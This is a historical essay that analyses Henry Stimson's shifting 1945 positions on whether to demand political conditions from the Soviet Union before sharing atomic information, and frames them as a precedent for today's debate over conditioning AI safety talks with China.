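# Linkage or trust first: offering technology cooperation to a rival, from Stimson's atomic proposals to AI talks with China

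## What was on offer in 1945, and three kinds of condition

In July 1945 Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, gave President Harry Truman a paper titled *Reflections on the Basic Problems Which Confront Us*. In it he doubted that the United States could safely share its atomic discovery with the Soviet Union, under any system of control, until Moscow put into effect the freedoms its constitution promised. In September, in his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he wrote that the Soviets would so resent a demand for such changes as a condition of sharing that it would make a freer Russia harder to achieve.

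A government that leads in a dangerous technology can ask a rival for something before cooperating, or cooperate first and hope to get something in return. In 1945, Stimson argued for one course and then the other within two months, both times about cooperating with the Soviet Union on atomic energy. Americans now face the same choice over artificial intelligence. They disagree about whether talks with China on AI safety should depend on China's conduct on trade, human rights or security, and whether the United States should offer advanced chips in return for safety commitments.

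### The bomb and the people who knew of it

Stimson oversaw the weapon he was writing about. He had been Secretary of War from 1911 to 1913 and Secretary of State under Herbert Hoover from 1929 to 1933, and Franklin Roosevelt brought him back to the War Department in 1940. By his own account in *Why We Used the Atomic Bomb* (1947), Roosevelt put him on a small committee on atomic policy in the autumn of 1941, with Vice President Henry Wallace, General George Marshall and two science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. From May 1943 until he left office on 21 September 1945, he answered directly to the president for the whole project. Much of the evidence for his thinking comes from a diary he dictated at home in the evenings, though Cengage warns in its guide to the diaries that his account of daily events often seems incomplete.

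The Manhattan Project was the US Army's program to build an atomic bomb. Stimson called it S-1 in his diary and called the discovery X in his July paper, while the British used the name Tube Alloys. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, estimated in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that each bomb would have the force of 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. The first test, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, succeeded. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later. Stimson therefore wrote his July paper while the weapon was still a secret from the public, and his September paper when the world knew that the United States had it and would use it.

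Very few people, even at the top of the government, knew about the atomic bomb project during the war, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. As a senator, Truman had accepted Stimson's assurance that the project had to stay secret from him. He grasped its full scope only at a briefing on 25 April 1945, about two weeks after Roosevelt's death made him president. Groves came to the briefing by a back door to avoid the press, according to William Burr's *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005).

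Britain, by contrast, was a partner. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, the two governments promised not to use the bomb against a third country, or give a third country information about it, unless both consented. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Winston Churchill extended the partnership at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. Their agreement, *The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal* (1944), provides for full collaboration after the defeat of Japan and rejects a suggestion that they tell the world about the bomb in order to seek an international agreement on its control. Roosevelt showed this paper to none of his advisers, and Truman became president without knowing that it existed. As written, the Quebec terms required the United States to get British consent before giving Moscow information about the bomb.

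The Soviet Union was an ally too, and the Americans and British told it nothing about the bomb, but it found out through spies. According to the Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), Soviet intelligence learned of Anglo-American talk of an atomic bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the US Army set up its project. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed on detailed weapon designs from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bomb. Theodore Hall, another physicist there, and David Greenglass, an Army machinist, passed on more information. Los Alamos National Laboratory now counts a fourth spy on its wartime staff, Oscar Seborer, whose role became public only in 2019. American security officials had caught some informants at Berkeley and Chicago in 1943 and 1944, so they knew Moscow was spying on the project, but they missed the most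 important spies.

### What "sharing" could mean

In his September letter, Stimson wrote of "sharing the atomic bomb with Russia", a phrase that could cover at least four acts. The United States would have given up far more in some than in others, and a person could sensibly favor one and oppose another.

The smallest offer was to tell Moscow that the bomb existed. On 16 June 1945, four physicists who advised the government, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended that Washington tell Russia, France and China about the work before using the weapon, and invite suggestions on how to cooperate. The Atomic Heritage Foundation reproduces their report as *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945). Stimson had set up the Interim Committee in May, with himself as chairman, to advise on the use of the bomb and on postwar policy. On 21 June the committee recommended that Truman inform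 Stalin at the coming summit in Potsdam, outside Berlin. Burr reports that the committee thought postwar cooperation on atomic energy would need Soviet confidence. But in a diary entry of 19 July, which the State Department's Office of the Historian prints in an *Editor's Note*, Stimson recorded that he and Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, both felt doubtful about notifying the Russians.

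Truman did little more than the minimum on 24 July. After a session he strolled over to Stalin, without his interpreter, and mentioned a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but he did not propose talks. Stalin said he was glad and hoped the Americans would use it well against Japan. He already knew about the bomb from his spies, so he learned almost nothing from the remark. A fuller disclosure would have mattered to him only as a sign of how the Americans meant to treat him, and the Interim Committee had been hoping for such a sign.

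Exchanging basic science would have gone further, though perhaps not by much, because chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, the splitting of the atomic nucleus, before the war, and any well-read physicist could see that an explosive chain reaction was possible. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr argued for full publicity and international cooperation, but Churchill flatly rejected the idea, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the program. Bush took a similar position to Bohr's inside the government. In a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), he reported telling Stimson that complete scientific interchange among all countries would make a secret race for weapons much less likely, whereas a closed Anglo-American monopoly might drive Russia to extraordinary secret efforts. At his last cabinet meeting, Stimson distinguished between science and industry and said that the United States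 had no secret to give away because "the secret will give itself away", according to the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945*.

That was truer of the physics than of production methods, meaning the plants, processes and designs that turn uranium into a working bomb. These were the part of the American lead that a rival would want most, and Washington could never take them back once it had shared them. In the memorandum he used to brief Truman in April, Stimson noted that scientists in many countries knew parts of the process but few knew all of it. He did not propose to give away the full process. On 6 June he told Truman that the United States would not disclose secrets under any conditions before international control was in place. In September he suggested an exchange of future developments with commercial or humanitarian uses.

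The remaining meaning was membership of a system of control, in which the countries that could build bombs would accept common limits and, in most versions, inspection. In 1944 Bush and Conant sketched an international organization under which scientists would exchange information freely, with unimpeded access to atomic laboratories, industrial plants and military facilities throughout the world, including those in the United States. Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy and then his successor, used this meaning when he restated the September plan for Truman in *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs*. He described the plan as an agreement to limit the bomb as an instrument of war and to encourage peaceful uses.

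Nobody had settled what such a system would look like. The *Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting* (1945) for 19 July, two days before Truman received Stimson's paper, show that members put off a Bush and Conant proposal for control through the United Nations until after Potsdam. So in July Stimson was weighing a condition for joining a system that his own government had not designed. In the autumn, advocates of control still disagreed about its form. Stimson wanted Washington to approach Moscow directly, with British backing, while Bush, according to the Department of Energy, preferred multilateral negotiation at the United Nations.

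### The conditions

Linkage means making agreement on one issue depend on what the other side does on another. In a clear case of this, Stimson and Truman agreed on 6 June 1945 that an atomic partnership with Moscow would depend on settlements in Eastern Europe and Manchuria.

Trust-first engagement means offering cooperation on an issue before the rival has changed its regime or conceded anything on other issues. In a small example from November 1945, Bush and Groves suggested that the United States store its bomb material in a form not ready for use, as "partial proof of our good will". The Office of the Historian has published their paper.

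Compartmentalization means that once talks on one issue have begun, they continue regardless of disputes on others. In September 1945 there were no atomic talks with Moscow to protect. The nearest example is Stimson's wish to keep the approach on the bomb clear of threats, or near threats, in the peace negotiations. A government that starts talks without outside conditions has not committed itself to compartmentalization, and can still walk out when a dispute arises on another issue.

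The demands themselves come in three kinds, and Stimson at one time or another supported all of them.

| Kind of condition | What the leading state asks of its rival | Example from 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal condition | To change its political system or its treatment of its own citizens | The Soviet Union puts its constitution into effect before it shares in the discovery (Stimson, July) |
| External condition | To give way on another matter between the states, such as territory, trade or arms sales | Settlement of "the Polish, Rumanian, Yugoslavian, and Manchurian problems" (Stimson and Truman, June, in Burr) |
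| Same-issue reciprocity | To match a step on the issue with its own step on that issue | The United States stops work on bombs if the Soviets and the British stop too (Stimson, September) |

Internal and external conditions are both forms of linkage, but same-issue reciprocity is not, and it is compatible with trust-first engagement. A government that trusts first can still ask for something in return, though the phrase "trusting first" suggests otherwise. In his September plan, Stimson asked for a lot on the bomb but nothing on Poland or the secret police.

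Stimson's position in July is hard to place in the table. He thought Soviet freedom of speech desirable in itself and wanted to use the American lead to promote it, but he also believed that no control organization could work if a leading member was a secret-police state. On the second ground, the demand is less a concession sought on a separate issue than a claim about what control requires. If that claim is right, dropping the condition gains nothing, because the agreement would fail anyway. Otherwise the condition is ordinary linkage, and the only question is whether the other side will accept it.

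### Why the order of steps matters

All of this was urgent because the American lead was temporary. In April Stimson told Truman that it was practically certain to end, but estimates of when varied widely. Bush and Conant had written in 1944 that the Soviets could develop a bomb in three or four years, while Groves thought they would need twenty. Stimson's September memorandum gave a range of four to twenty years. These were guesses based on very little evidence, since neither the American nor the British secret service had a single agent in Moscow during the war.

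The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, just under four years after the September memorandum and some sixteen years earlier than Groves had predicted. Its design was virtually identical to that of the device tested in New Mexico. The Department of Energy's historians estimate that espionage saved the Soviets at least twelve to eighteen months, so without it the test would probably have come no earlier than the second half of 1950.

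A condition is less useful to the leader if the rival can catch up before meeting it. If the lead will last four years and the change demanded will take ten, the rival will have its own bomb long before the condition falls due, built outside any agreement. The rival also has a reason to stall from the start, because each year of its own progress reduces what the leader has left to offer. Moscow could judge this well in 1945, since it knew how its own program was going and, thanks to Fuchs and other spies, a fair amount about the American one.

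The three kinds of condition take different amounts of time to meet. Two governments can match steps on the same issue as soon as they agree to. A territorial settlement might take one conference or several. A change in how a state treats its citizens takes the longest, and Stimson came to expect only gradual change in Russia. An internal condition is therefore the most likely to remain unmet when the lead that was supposed to secure it is gone.

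Still, a short lead is a reason to act quickly, not necessarily to be generous. James Byrnes, soon to be Truman's Secretary of State, wanted to push research and production as fast as possible and use the monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable. A 1946 paper by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, started from the premise that American preeminence "will wane with the passage of time". It concluded that the United States should lead the way to international control before others had the weapon. The Office of the Historian also prints this paper. Someone who accepts its premise could press demands harder while they still carry weight, or drop those that would take a long time to meet and seek an agreement at once.

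Going first also carries a risk, which depends on what the leader gives. Stimson admitted that an early approach gambled on Soviet good faith and might bring a Soviet bomb a little sooner. If Washington had given away production methods and the gamble had failed, it could not have taken them back. The storage plan of Bush and Groves risked far less. They wrote that its only drawback was that the United States would need time to prepare before it could turn the material into bombs, and it could reverse the step whenever it chose. The plan was weak on proof, because Bush and Groves proposed to invite Soviet inspectors only once a workable international inspection system was in operation. Until then, Moscow would have had only Washington's word for where the material was.

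## Stimson's case for asking a political price, December 1944 to July 1945

By the end of 1944, Stimson had decided that Moscow should give something in return for a share in the atomic project, but he had not decided what. On 31 December he and Roosevelt discussed how much the Soviets had found out about the work. According to his diary, quoted in Bernstein's *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945* (1975), Stimson told the president that the United States should not confide in the Russians "until we were sure to get a real quid pro quo from our frankness". He knew they were spying but believed they had learned nothing important yet. In fact, the best-placed spies had escaped notice. He also said he had no illusions about keeping the secret permanently. Roosevelt said he thought he agreed.

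Roosevelt and Stimson did not discuss particular concessions, and Bernstein suspects that they might have disagreed about what to demand. They agreed only to keep the Soviets out for the time being. If they knew that Moscow was already aware of the atomic project, they would have given up little by disclosing it officially. Bernstein admits he has no direct evidence of their reasons, but he guesses they feared that an official disclosure would bring questions and then a request to take part. As long as Washington said nothing, the Soviets could not raise the subject without admitting to espionage.

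Roosevelt met Stalin at Yalta in February 1945 and raised neither the bomb nor a loan that the Soviets wanted. Bernstein thinks he was keeping both in reserve as leverage. At his last meeting with Stimson, on 15 March, Roosevelt accepted that he would have to choose between continued secrecy with Britain and international control with shared information, but he died on 12 April without choosing.

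### From an unnamed price to four settlements

On 25 April, Stimson wrote in a briefing memorandum for Truman that whether to share the weapon, and on what terms, would become "a primary question of our foreign relations". Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*, a collection of documents for his book of that name, highlights Stimson's statement in the same memorandum that the United States, having made the weapon, bore a moral responsibility for any disaster to civilization that it helped to cause.

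On 14 May Stimson told John McCloy, his assistant secretary, that the United States held a "royal straight flush" against Moscow, because the Russians needed American help and industry and the new weapon would be unique. The next day he called the bomb the "master card" and said it would be terrible to play for such high stakes without it. Bernstein reads this as advice to put off some negotiations until the test in New Mexico, so that Washington would know whether it had to make concessions to the Soviets, rather than advice to force a confrontation. On 21 May Truman told the former ambassador Joseph Davies that he was delaying his meeting with Stalin until after the test. As Burr notes, Gar Alperovitz treats that remark as evidence that Truman meant to use the bomb for diplomatic pressure, while Robert Maddox and Gabriel Kolko deny that the date of the meeting had anything to do with intimidating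 the Soviets.

On 6 June Stimson and Truman finally specified what to ask of Moscow in return for atomic cooperation. Stimson raised the question, and Truman said he had been thinking of the same things: settlements over Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria. Some of these disputes were about how Moscow's neighbors would be governed, but none of the conditions required Stalin to change anything inside the Soviet Union.

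In Eastern Europe, the two men hoped to reopen matters on which Roosevelt had given way. Bernstein argues that Roosevelt accepted a Soviet sphere in the Balkans only because he lacked the power to prevent it, and that he probably counted on American aid and the bomb to change the arrangement later. In Manchuria, the concern was partly trade. In an undated diary entry from before 14 July, printed by the State Department, Stimson describes giving Truman a memorandum on Dairen, a Manchurian port. He thought Soviet plans for the port conflicted with the Open Door policy, the long-standing American demand for equal commercial access to China, and he repeatedly warned Truman to make sure the Russians did not shut out American trade.

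Stimson had reason to doubt that he could get a Manchurian settlement this way. In May, the State Department had asked him whether the United States needed Soviet help against Japan badly enough to honor the Far Eastern concessions made at Yalta. He replied that the Soviets would enter the war for their own reasons and on their own schedule, and that their army could take most of what Roosevelt had conceded anyway. Under the June condition, then, Moscow would have had to accept limits on gains it could make by force, in return for a partnership nobody had defined. Stimson does not seem to have counted on Moscow accepting them. On 24 July, according to Wellerstein, he gave Truman a strategic reason for sparing Kyoto: bombing it might embitter the Japanese, and the United States would want a friendly Japan if Russia committed aggression in Manchuria.

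Bernstein finds no evidence that either man planned in June to threaten the Soviets with the bomb to get these settlements. He adds that they obviously realized Moscow would see an American monopoly as dangerous and might make concessions to end it. Because the offer's appeal depended partly on that fear, the Soviets could have felt threatened by a proposal that Stimson thought of as an exchange.

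### The paper of 19 July

By the time of the Potsdam conference, Stimson had moved some way toward telling Stalin about the weapon. On 3 July he advised Truman to do so if the two leaders seemed to be on good terms, and to say that he looked forward to discussing international control later. What Stimson saw in Germany made him more reluctant. In diary extracts printed with the July paper, he described an atmosphere of repression felt by everyone who dealt with Soviet rule there. American and Russian soldiers seemed to like each other, he wrote, but Americans who worked with Soviet officials felt very differently. Most of the Americans who had seen the Russians at close quarters thought the United States had been too easy on them.

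Late in the afternoon of 19 July he talked this over with McCloy and his aide Harvey Bundy, then dictated *Reflections on the Basic Problems Which Confront Us*. The short paper has seven numbered points and discusses the bomb only in the last.

Stimson argued that the great problem of the future was stable relations between the Western democracies and Russia. He attributed the difficulty to their different political systems. He thought a nation with free speech and free elections and a nation controlled from above by a secret police could not understand each other, however hard they tried. He also thought an autocracy could not have a permanent policy, because its policy depended on the life of one man. If Washington came to an understanding with Stalin, his successor might do something entirely different.

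Stimson next argued that any organization of people under this kind of control must be suspicious, and that Soviet suspicion was daily defeating American efforts to cooperate. He thought a permanent world organization containing both systems would keep breaking down because mutual suspicion would cause misunderstandings. He refused to accept this as permanent, writing that doing so would almost inevitably lead to another war and the destruction of civilization.

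Stimson saw an opening in the Soviet constitution of 1936, which on paper guaranteed freedom of speech, assembly and the press. He called it Stalin's "proposal" and the "proposed constitution", although a Soviet congress had adopted it more than eight years earlier. Citing it had a diplomatic advantage, because Washington would be asking Stalin to carry out his own law rather than copy the American Bill of Rights. But the example also undermined Stimson's hopes, because a government that could adopt those guarantees and ignore them for eight years could also sign a treaty on atomic energy and ignore it.

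He then asked when and how the United States could act "without doing more harm than good". The means he listed were private diplomatic talks about the reasons for American distrust, open public discussion, and conditions on any territory, loans, bases or other concessions Russia might ask for. He called how far such conditions could reach "a serious problem", and thought that at the start they might only soften some of the local effects of the police state.

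In June, Stimson had planned to offer Moscow a share in atomic energy in return for a settlement in Poland or Manchuria. In July, he included territory among the things Washington could grant in return for freedom inside Russia. Washington could hardly pursue both plans fully, because giving way on a Soviet territorial claim to win some freedom of speech would mean giving up part of what it had hoped to gain in June.

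In his last point, Stimson applied his argument to X, the discovery itself. He thought the international organization that the Interim Committee wanted could not work if one of its dominant members was a secret-police state. He therefore doubted that the United States could share the discovery before Russia put its constitution into effect. If that change had to come first, he argued, Americans should go slowly in disclosing anything or agreeing to Russian participation. Meanwhile, they should keep looking for ways to use their head start, and Russia's wish to take part, to bring the political change nearer.

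### Why a closed state might be a bad partner

Stimson did not prove everything he asserted. He did not mention inspection in the paper, though it gives the best reason to think he was right. A limit on atomic bombs protects a country only if that country has a fair chance of catching a breach. Inspectors can visit declared plants, but a government that intends to cheat will build somewhere else. To find a hidden plant, outsiders need leads from inside the country. Censors and secret police can silence the people who might supply them, but in a free society a lead might come from many people, such as a worker with a grievance, a reporter curious about a new town, a legislator who wants to know where the money went, or a physicist writing to a colleague abroad.

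Secrecy also hurts a closed government that keeps its word. It cannot easily prove its compliance, because other countries have learned to discount what it says. They continue some work of their own in case it is cheating, and when it notices, it grows more suspicious of them. This is the mutual suspicion that Stimson described, arising here under a control agreement. And a ruler who faces no election, independent court or free press suffers few consequences at home for breaking a promise, while his successor has no domestic reason to keep it.

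The wartime record of spying supports some of this. If the two governments had signed an agreement in 1945 that relied on each monitoring the other with its existing means, the Soviets would have been able to see much more than the Americans, because they had sources inside Los Alamos.

The Manhattan Project is a difficult case for the argument because it shows that free institutions do not reliably expose a secret weapons program, at least in wartime. The United States had a free press and an elected legislature, yet it spent about $2 billion on a weapon that almost nobody in Congress knew about. According to Bernstein, Truman as president continued to conceal from Congress even the scale of the atomic partnership with Britain. Stimson could have answered that wartime secrecy was exceptional and that an American government would struggle to maintain it for years in peacetime, but he did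 not discuss the point.

Stimson's remark about policy dying with a ruler also applies in part to the United States, since Truman inherited the Hyde Park agreement without knowing of it. Yet Roosevelt's broad policy outlived him. Bernstein explains that Truman kept Roosevelt's advisers and their assumptions, and that he would have risked political damage at home if the public learned that he had reversed course and shared a $2 billion weapon with Moscow. Public opinion can hold a new president to an old policy, as Stimson's argument requires, but so can inherited advisers, and an autocrat's successor may have those too.

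Whether Stimson asked for too much depends on how much freedom inspectors need in the country around them. A police state could in principle grant the unimpeded access that Bush and Conant had proposed in 1944 and still censor its newspapers. A demand for access would also be same-issue reciprocity, since the United States would open its own plants too. Stimson wanted free speech, free assembly and a free press. If inspectors who can go anywhere could find a hidden plant on their own, he was asking for more than control required. If they also need people who can talk to them without fear, he had identified a real requirement, but protecting scientists and workers who speak to inspectors would meet much of it without anything close to a bill of rights. There is therefore a strong case for openness about atomic work, and a weaker one for delaying control until Russia is free.

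### Whether the bomb could buy a freer Russia

Stimson put two ideas side by side at the end of his paper: that control required a free Russia, and that the United States could obtain one by withholding the secret of the bomb. The second does not follow from the first. If Moscow would never give up its system, whatever it was offered, withholding the secret would only gain time.

Averell Harriman, the American ambassador in Moscow, came close to that bleaker view. When Stimson showed him the paper on 20 July, Harriman said its analysis of the differences between the two countries was exactly correct, but he was pessimistic about getting Russia to change its system in any way. Stimson noted that Harriman had grown depressed by the situation after nearly four years in Russia. They talked for a long time, and Stimson was deeply troubled to hear such despair from a man whose judgment he respected.

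Stimson did not record Harriman's reasons, but one was probably that the secret police helped to keep Stalin in power, so the demand threatened his own survival in a way that demands over a border or a port did not. In return he would have received a share in a project that his spies were already reporting on. Stimson assumed a strong "Russian desire to participate" but did not estimate what Moscow would concede to satisfy it.

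Stimson also did not say how anyone would know when Russia had met the condition. He expected only small improvements at first, yet he wrote of waiting until the constitution was in effective action, and he named no point in between at which Washington would begin to share. Without one, Stalin could release some prisoners or let a newspaper print a complaint, keep control of the prisons and the press, and claim he had done enough. Washington could also accept real reforms and keep asking for more, so a Soviet leader willing to make them would have had little assurance of getting anything in return.

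Truman received the *Reflections* on 21 July, the same day Stimson brought him Groves's full report of the successful test. According to Wellerstein, Truman told Stimson that the report gave him "an entirely new feeling of confidence". The next morning he handed the *Reflections* back to Stimson and said that he had read it and agreed with it. Stimson's diary does not record which parts he meant. Truman had just learned how powerful the bomb was, which may have made it easy for him to agree that the American lead could change Russia.

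Truman's agreement committed him to very little, because Stimson had told him beforehand that the paper was unofficial and did not even contain Stimson's "matured opinions". Stimson told Truman that he thought the analysis was correct, but he described the program as something he "hoped might sometime be done". He was more confident that a police state made a dangerous partner than that the United States could do anything about it, a distinction Harriman had also made.

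On 25 July Stimson met Stalin for eighteen minutes. According to his note of the talk, *Conference With Generalissimo Stalin* (Stimson, 1945), he thanked Stalin for supporting the Channel landings, said that their two countries had never had a dispute because their "natural objectives were the same", and hoped that Allied commanders would get along as well as their soldiers did. The note contains nothing about free speech, the secret police or the bomb. The meeting was a farewell courtesy and a poor occasion for criticizing the Soviet police. But six days earlier Stimson had written a paper that listed private talks about the reasons for American distrust as the first method, and by September he was advising Truman not to make the demand.

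## Stimson's case for trusting first, September 1945

Over the summer of 1945, Stimson changed his mind about how to deal with the Soviet government, though his opinion of it did not improve. In his letter to Truman of 11 September, he wrote that he was still convinced it was important for Russia to change its attitude toward individual liberty. But he no longer believed that the United States could use the bomb to force that change, and he thought it would be dangerous to delay approaching Moscow until the change came.

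### From Potsdam to the Adirondacks

Stimson had reason to doubt his July program the day after he dictated it, when Harriman told him how unlikely Russia was to change its system. At Potsdam on 22 July, according to a diary entry published by the Office of the Historian, Churchill told Stimson that Truman had seemed "evidently much fortified" at the previous day's meeting and had flatly refused some Soviet demands. Churchill understood why only when he read Groves's report on the test. The bomb had made Truman firmer before he mentioned it to Stalin, and by September Stimson was worrying about this kind of unspoken pressure.

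When Stimson (1945) argued in late July for sparing Kyoto, he feared embittering the Japanese and still thought of Russia as a possible aggressor. In September he again weighed an immediate advantage against long resentment, this time warning that American handling of the bomb might embitter the Russians for good.

A few days after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stimson had a small heart attack and decided to resign, according to Chace's *Foreign Affairs* article *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (1996). On 13 August, with Japan about to surrender, he and his wife left Washington to rest in the Adirondack Mountains. There he concluded that the United States would fail if it kept atomic technology secret and used its monopoly to dictate Soviet policy at home and abroad. He was giving up both the territorial bargain he had discussed with Truman in June and the July demand for freedoms in the Soviet Union.

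Stimson asked McCloy to help him turn these thoughts into a memorandum for the president. Chace describes the plan at this stage as one in which the Soviets would stop trying to develop atomic weapons, while the United States would share information on peaceful uses and promise not to use the bomb in war. The United States could have kept making bombs under this plan, but by September Stimson was proposing that it stop too.

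Chace also writes that the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki shook Stimson, and dates Stimson's change of mind to the aftermath. Stimson may well have been shaken, but he did not decide that using the bomb had been wrong. In 1947, in *Why We Used the Atomic Bomb*, he still called it "our least abhorrent choice". In his September memorandum, he discussed the bomb's effect on world politics but did not mention the people it had killed. After the bombing, Washington could also no longer make its smallest possible offer, which was to tell Moscow that the weapon existed.

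Before Stimson proposed in July to use the American monopoly to change Russia, he had told both Roosevelt and Truman that it would not last. His change of mind therefore can't be explained by his learning in August that the monopoly would be short.

### Byrnes and the bomb in his pocket

McCloy returned to Washington in August and raised the ideas with Byrnes, who was then Secretary of State and preparing for a meeting of foreign ministers in London. Byrnes thought the Soviets would take a long time to catch up with the Americans. In Chace's account, he told McCloy that "the Russians were only sensitive to power", and that with the bomb "in his hip pocket" he expected to come back with real gains, even if he never expressly threatened anyone with it. McCloy went back to the mountains discouraged.

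Stimson got the same answer himself on 4 September, in a long talk with Byrnes after a cabinet lunch. He wrote in his diary that Byrnes was "very much against any attempt to cooperate with Stalin" and looked to the bomb as a great weapon to get him through the conference. Later that day Stimson met Truman for fifteen minutes and told him that Byrnes's approach would mean a return to power politics. According to the Department of Energy, Stimson claimed only that his own plan had "less dangers" than Byrnes's.

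Byrnes cannot have started the change, because Stimson was already working on the alternative with McCloy when he heard Byrnes's views. But Byrnes probably influenced how Stimson argued for the alternative. Byrnes had spoken of a bomb in his hip pocket, and Stimson warned in the memorandum against negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip". Byrnes had said he need not threaten anyone expressly, and Stimson advised against an approach that followed "express or implied threats or near threats". Stimson thought that if the Soviets knew about the bomb and felt its pressure, an American could damage relations without ever mentioning it.

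Stimson was now quarrelling with Byrnes, who proposed to use the bomb much as Stimson himself had wanted to in May, when he called it the master card.

Stimson insisted on going through the finished memorandum with Truman in person, and they read it together on 12 September. According to Chace, Truman agreed that "we must take Russia into our confidence". The president had also told Stimson in July that he agreed with the *Reflections*, so within eight weeks he had endorsed two papers that gave nearly opposite advice about what to ask of Moscow first.

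### Why he dropped the demand for a freer Russia

In the covering letter, Stimson reminded Truman that they had talked at Potsdam about whether the United States could safely share the bomb while Russia was still a police state. He argued that demanding a freer Russia as a condition of sharing was a bad way to get one, though he did not say that sharing with a police state would be safe.

Stimson's main reason was that the Soviets would resent the demand so much that a freer Russia would become less likely. This is a stronger claim than Harriman's. If Moscow refused, Washington would lose some time and could try something else, but Stimson thought that asking would itself do harm. He gave no evidence for this in the letter. The best support is in his Potsdam diary, where he described the Russians as "crusaders for their own system" who suspected any outsider of trying to interfere with it.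 If he was right, Soviet leaders would have heard a request for free speech as an attempt to weaken them, and any reformers inside the country might have looked like foreign agents.

He also thought Russia would change too slowly for the United States to wait before approaching Moscow about the bomb. This part of the argument would hold even if Stalin had not resented the demand.

Finally, Stimson predicted that a closer relationship over the bomb would speed up the change in Russia, because the American approach would inspire trust and confidence. In July he had thought Russia must become freer before atomic control could work, but now he hoped cooperation on control would help make it freer. He did not explain how. Perhaps a government that feared attack less would find it harder to justify its secret police, or contact with foreigners would gradually weaken censorship. But Stalin could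 also have signed an atomic agreement, gained security from it, and left his police as they were.

The two papers also give different explanations of Soviet suspicion. In July, Stimson had traced it to the Soviet system of government, so American candor could not have removed it. In September he blamed much of it on American actions the Soviets could see, which Washington could change. Both explanations were probably partly true. If the Soviet system produced most of the suspicion, an American offer would have done little to reduce it, but if Soviet leaders were mostly frightened, they might have responded to one. Stimson did not try to reconcile the two accounts, and he never withdrew his July argument that a secret-police state could not be a reliable partner in control.

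### The case for approaching Moscow at once

In the memorandum itself, Stimson argued that waiting was dangerous. He wrote that many people saw the bomb as a substantial offset to the growth of Russian influence in Europe, and that the Soviet government had certainly noticed and would be strongly tempted to get the weapon as fast as possible. Britain was already in effect a partner, so unless Washington invited the Soviets in as well, they would face an "Anglo-Saxon bloc" that held the bomb against them. He expected this to lead to "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character".

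He added that there was evidence the Soviets might already have started. They had, which complicates his case. The Soviet program had begun while the Americans were still keeping their own work secret, so an offer in September could no longer prevent it. At best, an offer could have persuaded Stalin to slow or stop the program, which was harder than keeping him from starting because he already had scientists at work and officials with a stake in the project.

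Stimson thought the problem of the bomb "virtually dominated" relations with Russia. Without it, he believed, the two countries could have let mutual confidence grow with time. This granted some merit to his position in July, since patience would have been reasonable toward an ordinary rival. The bomb made patience unreasonable, because the way Washington approached Moscow about it might embitter relations beyond repair. The Soviets would then work harder on their own bomb and, having built it in that spirit, be much less willing to accept an agreement the United States might desperately need.

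Others were arguing about how soon the Soviets could make a bomb. Stimson wrote that whether it took them four years or twenty mattered much less than whether they were "willing and cooperative partners" when they could. Byrnes was counting on a long lead, but Stimson thought that using it to pressure the Soviets would only give their resentment more time to build.

That argument assumes that attitudes formed in 1945 would last. In July, however, Stimson had warned that an autocrat's successor might reverse his policies. If so, any trust Truman earned from Stalin, or any bitterness Byrnes caused, might end with Stalin's death. This weakens the case for a generous offer about as much as the case against pressure. An agreement might still have outlived Stalin if it had created habits and organizations that his successors found useful, but Stimson described no such habits or organizations.

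Stimson accepted that trusting the Soviets might bring them a bomb a little sooner, but he judged it a greater risk that continued pressure would destroy any chance of a lasting agreement. He left out a third possibility, that Moscow would sign an agreement to stop work and carry on in secret. The Soviets would then gain more than a slightly earlier bomb, because they would be catching up while the Americans stood still. Groves or Byrnes could have rejected his plan for this reason even if they accepted everything he wrote about resentment.

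Stimson also considered treating the bomb like any other weapon. Governments could keep their secrets, try to stay ahead, and rely on general caution to prevent its use, as they had done with poison gas. He rejected this because he saw the bomb as only a first step in a new control over nature, and as the climax of a race between humanity's power to destroy and its power of self-control. Even if he was right, that alone does not favor his approach over Byrnes's, because someone who believes a weapon could end civilization might be especially unwilling to gamble on a rival's good faith. Governments went on to follow the "old custom" he rejected. No country used an atomic bomb in war during the Cold War, so caution worked better than he had feared, but it did not prevent the arms race.

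### What the United States would offer

Stimson wanted to consult the British and then make Moscow a direct proposal. It had three parts, and in each the United States would ask something of the other side.

| Subject | What the United States would do | What it would ask in return |
|---|---|---|
| Making bombs | Stop improving or manufacturing the bomb as a military weapon | The Soviets and the British stop too |
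| Existing bombs and their use | Impound the bombs it had, and use none in war without Soviet and British consent | The Soviets and the British also promise to use none unless all three governments agree |
| Peaceful uses | Share the benefits of future commercial and humanitarian developments | A mutually satisfactory exchange with the other two |

Stimson's conditions all asked for Soviet reciprocity on atomic matters. He was trusting first only in the sense that he would raise the subject without asking for anything on free speech, Poland or Manchuria.

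The offer would still have required the United States to make concessions. In late July, according to a telegram to Stimson that Wellerstein reproduces, the project expected to have perhaps three more bombs ready in September and hoped for seven or more in December. Stimson was proposing to stop production just as it was about to speed up. He was also offering Moscow a veto over American use of the bomb, like the one Britain already had under the Quebec Agreement.

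The exchange might have looked less even from Moscow, where a suspicious official could have read the plan as a disguised attempt to make the American monopoly permanent. The Soviets had no bombs to impound, and a halt would have stopped their program before it produced any. The Americans would have kept their plants, their experienced engineers and a small stock of finished weapons. If the agreement had collapsed, the United States could have resumed work almost at once, while the Soviet Union would have lost the time it had spent complying. The veto would have been worth something in a crisis only if Stalin believed that an American president would respect it in a war.

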